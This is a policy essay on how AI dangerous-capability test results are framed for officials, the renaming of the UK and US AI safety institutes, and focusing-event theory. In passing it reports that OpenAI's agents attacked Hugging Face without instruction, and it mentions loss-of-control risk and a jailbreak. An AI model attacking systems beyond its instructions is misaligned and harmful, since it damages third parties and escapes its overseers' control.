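The state laws leave each developer to judge whether a test result shows a "material" risk. The developer or a testing body usually chooses the words in which officials hear about the result, and that wording can change what officials think the government should do. For example, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. A briefing could present this as a claim about what the model can do, how much it helps attackers, or how much harm to expect. Without further evidence, ten test runs support only a claim about what the model can do.

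### One result, three claims

| Claim | How a briefing might put it | What else officials need to know | What it asks of a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can take over a small company network by itself. | Whether it succeeds in more attempts, on other networks and against active defenders | Keep testing, and get early access to later models |
| Uplift | People with the model can carry out attacks that they couldn't before. | How the same people do with the tools they already have | Decide who may use the model |
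| Risk | The model will lead to more break-ins, or worse ones. | How many people would try, how many networks are vulnerable and what a break-in costs | Pay for defences, or restrict the model if the harm is large enough |

Even the capability claim can sound mild or alarming. Three in ten seems low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

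1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

A briefer could truthfully say either that the model usually fails or that a patient attacker would probably get in. The 83% figure assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, but a real network might.

AISI's test can't support an uplift claim because it had no human participants, so it couldn't compare people's performance with and without the model. The uplift found in such a comparison would also depend on who took part, since an expert might mainly save time, while a novice might gain a new ability.

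Uplift claims are easily exaggerated when repeated. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. An official who hears only "nearly five times the odds" may think the study was about making viruses. The later laboratory trial, which involved practical work, found no significant effect. To prevent such confusion, CSIS wants evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor, the obstacle that the model removes and the obstacles that remain. They should also say whether the same ability helps defenders.

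A risk claim needs the most evidence. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) breaks risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, a common approach in national security. It also recommends looking at the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. A rough version of the calculation is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

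Suppose that 200 groups each use the model to attack one weakly defended network a year, and that each break-in costs $500,000. At the three-in-ten success rate that AISI measured, they would cause 60 break-ins and $30 million of damage. If they would have managed 40 break-ins without the model, it adds only 20, or $10 million. If active defenders cut the model's success rate to one in 100, the groups would do better with their old methods. Every figure here except AISI's success rate is invented.

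Comparisons can also shift the burden of proof. Kevin Hassett of the White House's National Economic Council called for oversight like that of the Food and Drug Administration, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Under a similar rule, the developer would have to explain a result of three successes in ten, and officials would not have to show that harm was likely.

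Many people who work on national security already think AI increases the risk of biological weapons development. Between April and July 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. In the Institute for Security and Technology's discussion of the results, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one speaker reports that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased this risk. The speaker was surprised to find more agreement on this than among people who build biological models or have laboratory experience. The respondents' views may not be typical of officials in general, because nearly all of them had worked on AI policy and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns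 about AI risks.

### From safety to security

In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over 18 months. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department.

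The government denied that the work had changed direction. According to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), security risks were the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the same, Fortune (2025) reported. But when the institute opened in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. Both accounts may be accurate, since the staff could have concentrated on security while the official remit was wider. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

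The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", yet he gave the centre a largely national-security job. The department said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems. It would also be the industry's main contact in government and help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That last task could conflict with testing, because an alarming result could strengthen another country's case for regulation.

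Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission". Continuity seems the better description for tests of hacking and weapons.

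The two governments treated loss of control differently. Kyle's letter warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The American statement did not mention loss of control, although Biden's 2023 order had listed evasion of human control alongside weapons and hacking. The word "demonstrable" also favours dangers that a test can already show. Loss of control was harder to demonstrate in June 2025 than in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to.

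CAISI may change its name again. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill to write the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The House Science Committee's draft text (2026) would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with the up to $10 million Congress provided for 2026. The extra money would probably affect what the centre can test.

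Calling these dangers security risks probably helped keep them on the agenda through a change of US administration. It also gives security agencies a larger role. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that these agencies tend towards secrecy and central control and have traditionally had little part in domestic regulation. The NSA's classified cyber benchmark illustrates their concern.

### Focusing events and policy windows

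John Kingdon, who studied American health and transport policy, developed political science's best-known account of why governments take up some problems and leave others. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) summarises it. Kingdon described three "streams" that run more or less independently: problems that people want solved, policy ideas that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who is in power. A "policy window" is a short period in which advocates can join a problem to a ready solution while politicians are receptive.

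A policy window can open when an indicator changes, such as the crime rate, or when a "focusing event" suddenly draws attention to a problem. Kingdon used the term for disasters, symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland defines a potential focusing event more narrowly, as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. In *After Disaster*, he applied the idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

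The attack on Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, but the announcement of Mythos Preview doesn't, because the model had not harmed anyone. AISI's estimates of how fast hacking ability is growing are an indicator, and the box of test tubes that Rocco Casagrande took to the White House was a symbol. Kingdon thought symbols catch on when they express something people already vaguely sense, as the CAT scanner did for the rising cost of medicine. The test tubes fit this description, since some White House staff were probably already worried about biological weapons.

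A focusing event doesn't guarantee a change in policy. Birkland thinks it can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but people still disagree about what it means. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for instance, countries drew different conclusions about nuclear power. People could likewise use the Hugging Face attack to argue for mandatory incident reports, shutdown powers or just better isolation during tests.

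The theory explains the past much better than it predicts the future. Birkland admits that nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects appear, and he has looked for those effects over two years. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum essay, similarly complains that people often use "warning shot" for whatever event would convince them. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes a stricter definition under which a warning shot must be a global catastrophe. A "warning sign" is any event that increases concern about an existential risk. Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack would at most be warning signs. Another essay, *Warning shots*, disputes the common belief that governments will act only after a catastrophe. The US cyber order of June 2026 partly supports the essay, because no disaster came before it.

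The way officials define a problem also affects who deals with it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a "policy monopoly" as a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and which institutions handle it. For example, officials who see hacking models as a national security matter would naturally have the NSA judge them, while officials who see them as unsafe products would turn to a civilian regulator.

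Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control. Yet among those who answered questions on both the risk of an AI catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. In Kingdon's terms, these practitioners recognise the problem, but the policy ideas are not ready for a policy window.

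### What holds a lawmaker's attention

A few studies have applied these ideas to AI. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 US federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. The focusing events and indicators in them overwhelmingly concerned economic benefits and geopolitical rivalry. Many documents mentioned ethics in general terms but proposed few specific measures. This suggests that federal officials tended to see AI as a matter of national strength well before Mythos. However, the documents predate ChatGPT and don't show what persuaded anyone.

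In late 2021 Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators about AI and invited them to a webinar. Legislators were randomly assigned to receive a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, expert information, or only a description of the organisation behind the emails. They report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023) that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, relative to the plain description. Ethical and economic messages did equally well.

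*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) calls stories "at least as persuasive as expert information". But the study measured attention, through clicks, webinar registrations and attendance, rather than changes in votes. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages can even reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

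In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills. He found that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If the same holds in Washington, a company that privately briefs a few respected senators could influence many others who never see the evidence.

Nobody appears to have tested how officials respond when the same dangerous-capability result is framed as a claim about capability, uplift or risk. An experiment like the Schiffs' could test this cheaply.

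Public opinion may matter less than any of this while few voters care about the issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that in that case elites and institutions decide the outcome, and that without mass pressure the Trump administration would probably favour the technology industry. The cyber order partly supports this, since officials, company heads and advisers did most of the arguing over it.

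### What talk of weapons leaves out

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argue that policymakers have fixed on a hypothetical danger while armed forces already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets. They cite Lavender and two other AI systems used in Gaza, which they say contributed to many civilian deaths. They acknowledge that these are not general-purpose models like ChatGPT, but companies have been offering general-purpose models for similar military work.

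Khlaaf and colleagues' practical concern is personal data. Developers train commercial models on large amounts of it, and it could help an army or an adversary identify and track people. Limits on training compute or on publishing a model's weights don't address this. They suggest removing personal data from training sets and keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

The word "hypothetical" no longer fits hacking, which they discuss less, because AI agents have now broken into real organisations. It is still partly fair for biology. Their point that the debate omits military uses is stronger. An army using a model to select targets would not trigger the NSA's threshold or the companies' biology and cyber thresholds. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance was about the terms of a contract. Security practitioners do consider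 military uses, however. The respondents of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues named AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk.

In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf welcomed signs that the renamed British institute might examine military AI but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could approve systems too early. She wants evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry. Kyle's department takes the opposite view, that working with the companies lets the government test their models.

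In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that US policy never properly defined "weaponization" and used computing power as a substitute. Officials therefore had no agreed danger to judge rule changes against, so industrial interests could easily take over. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework to control exports of advanced chips and model weights. Within four months a new administration announced plans to rescind it, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

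Computing power is also a poor guide to military use. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine's forces run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models on modest hardware. They want officials to judge a system by what it can demonstrably do, using tests that change over time. The NSA's threshold is closer to this than a compute limit is, although outsiders can't examine it.

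Their definition of weaponization may be too broad to prevent the drift they describe. It covers any AI system able to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to create an "asymmetric advantage in conflict". Much ordinary military software meets that definition, so officials would still have to choose which systems to control, and companies would still lobby over the choice.

### Are the warnings marketing?

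A company that warns about a model usually also sells it. When it calls a model too dangerous to release, it also tells customers and investors that the model is very capable, and the alarm can lead to rules that large firms can afford more easily than small ones. Gupta and Reddie add that safety benchmarks funded by the industry can become "transparency theater", in which leading firms grade themselves.

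Anthropic responded mainly by making its claims about Mythos Preview easier to check, through the contractors' reviews and the published hashes. AISI, which does not sell models, also ran its own test. Neither effort fully removes the suspicion, because Anthropic chose what the contractors saw, and testers who depend on companies for access have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The lost sales and delays that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted are better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 also probably made the Fable 5 jailbreak look more serious to officials. Anthropic may not have foreseen this effect, but it makes alarming claims a riskier form of advertising. A warning with a commercial motive can still be true, so officials still have to check the evidence.

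Leicht and Phillips-Robins count David Sacks among those who dismiss most AI warnings as hypotheticals from "doomers", but they report that he conceded Mythos's cyber risks were "more on the real side". His concession is useful evidence because he was hard to convince. It covered only hacking, and Sacks had argued against the draft of the cyber order, so even officials who accept a risk claim can disagree about what to do.
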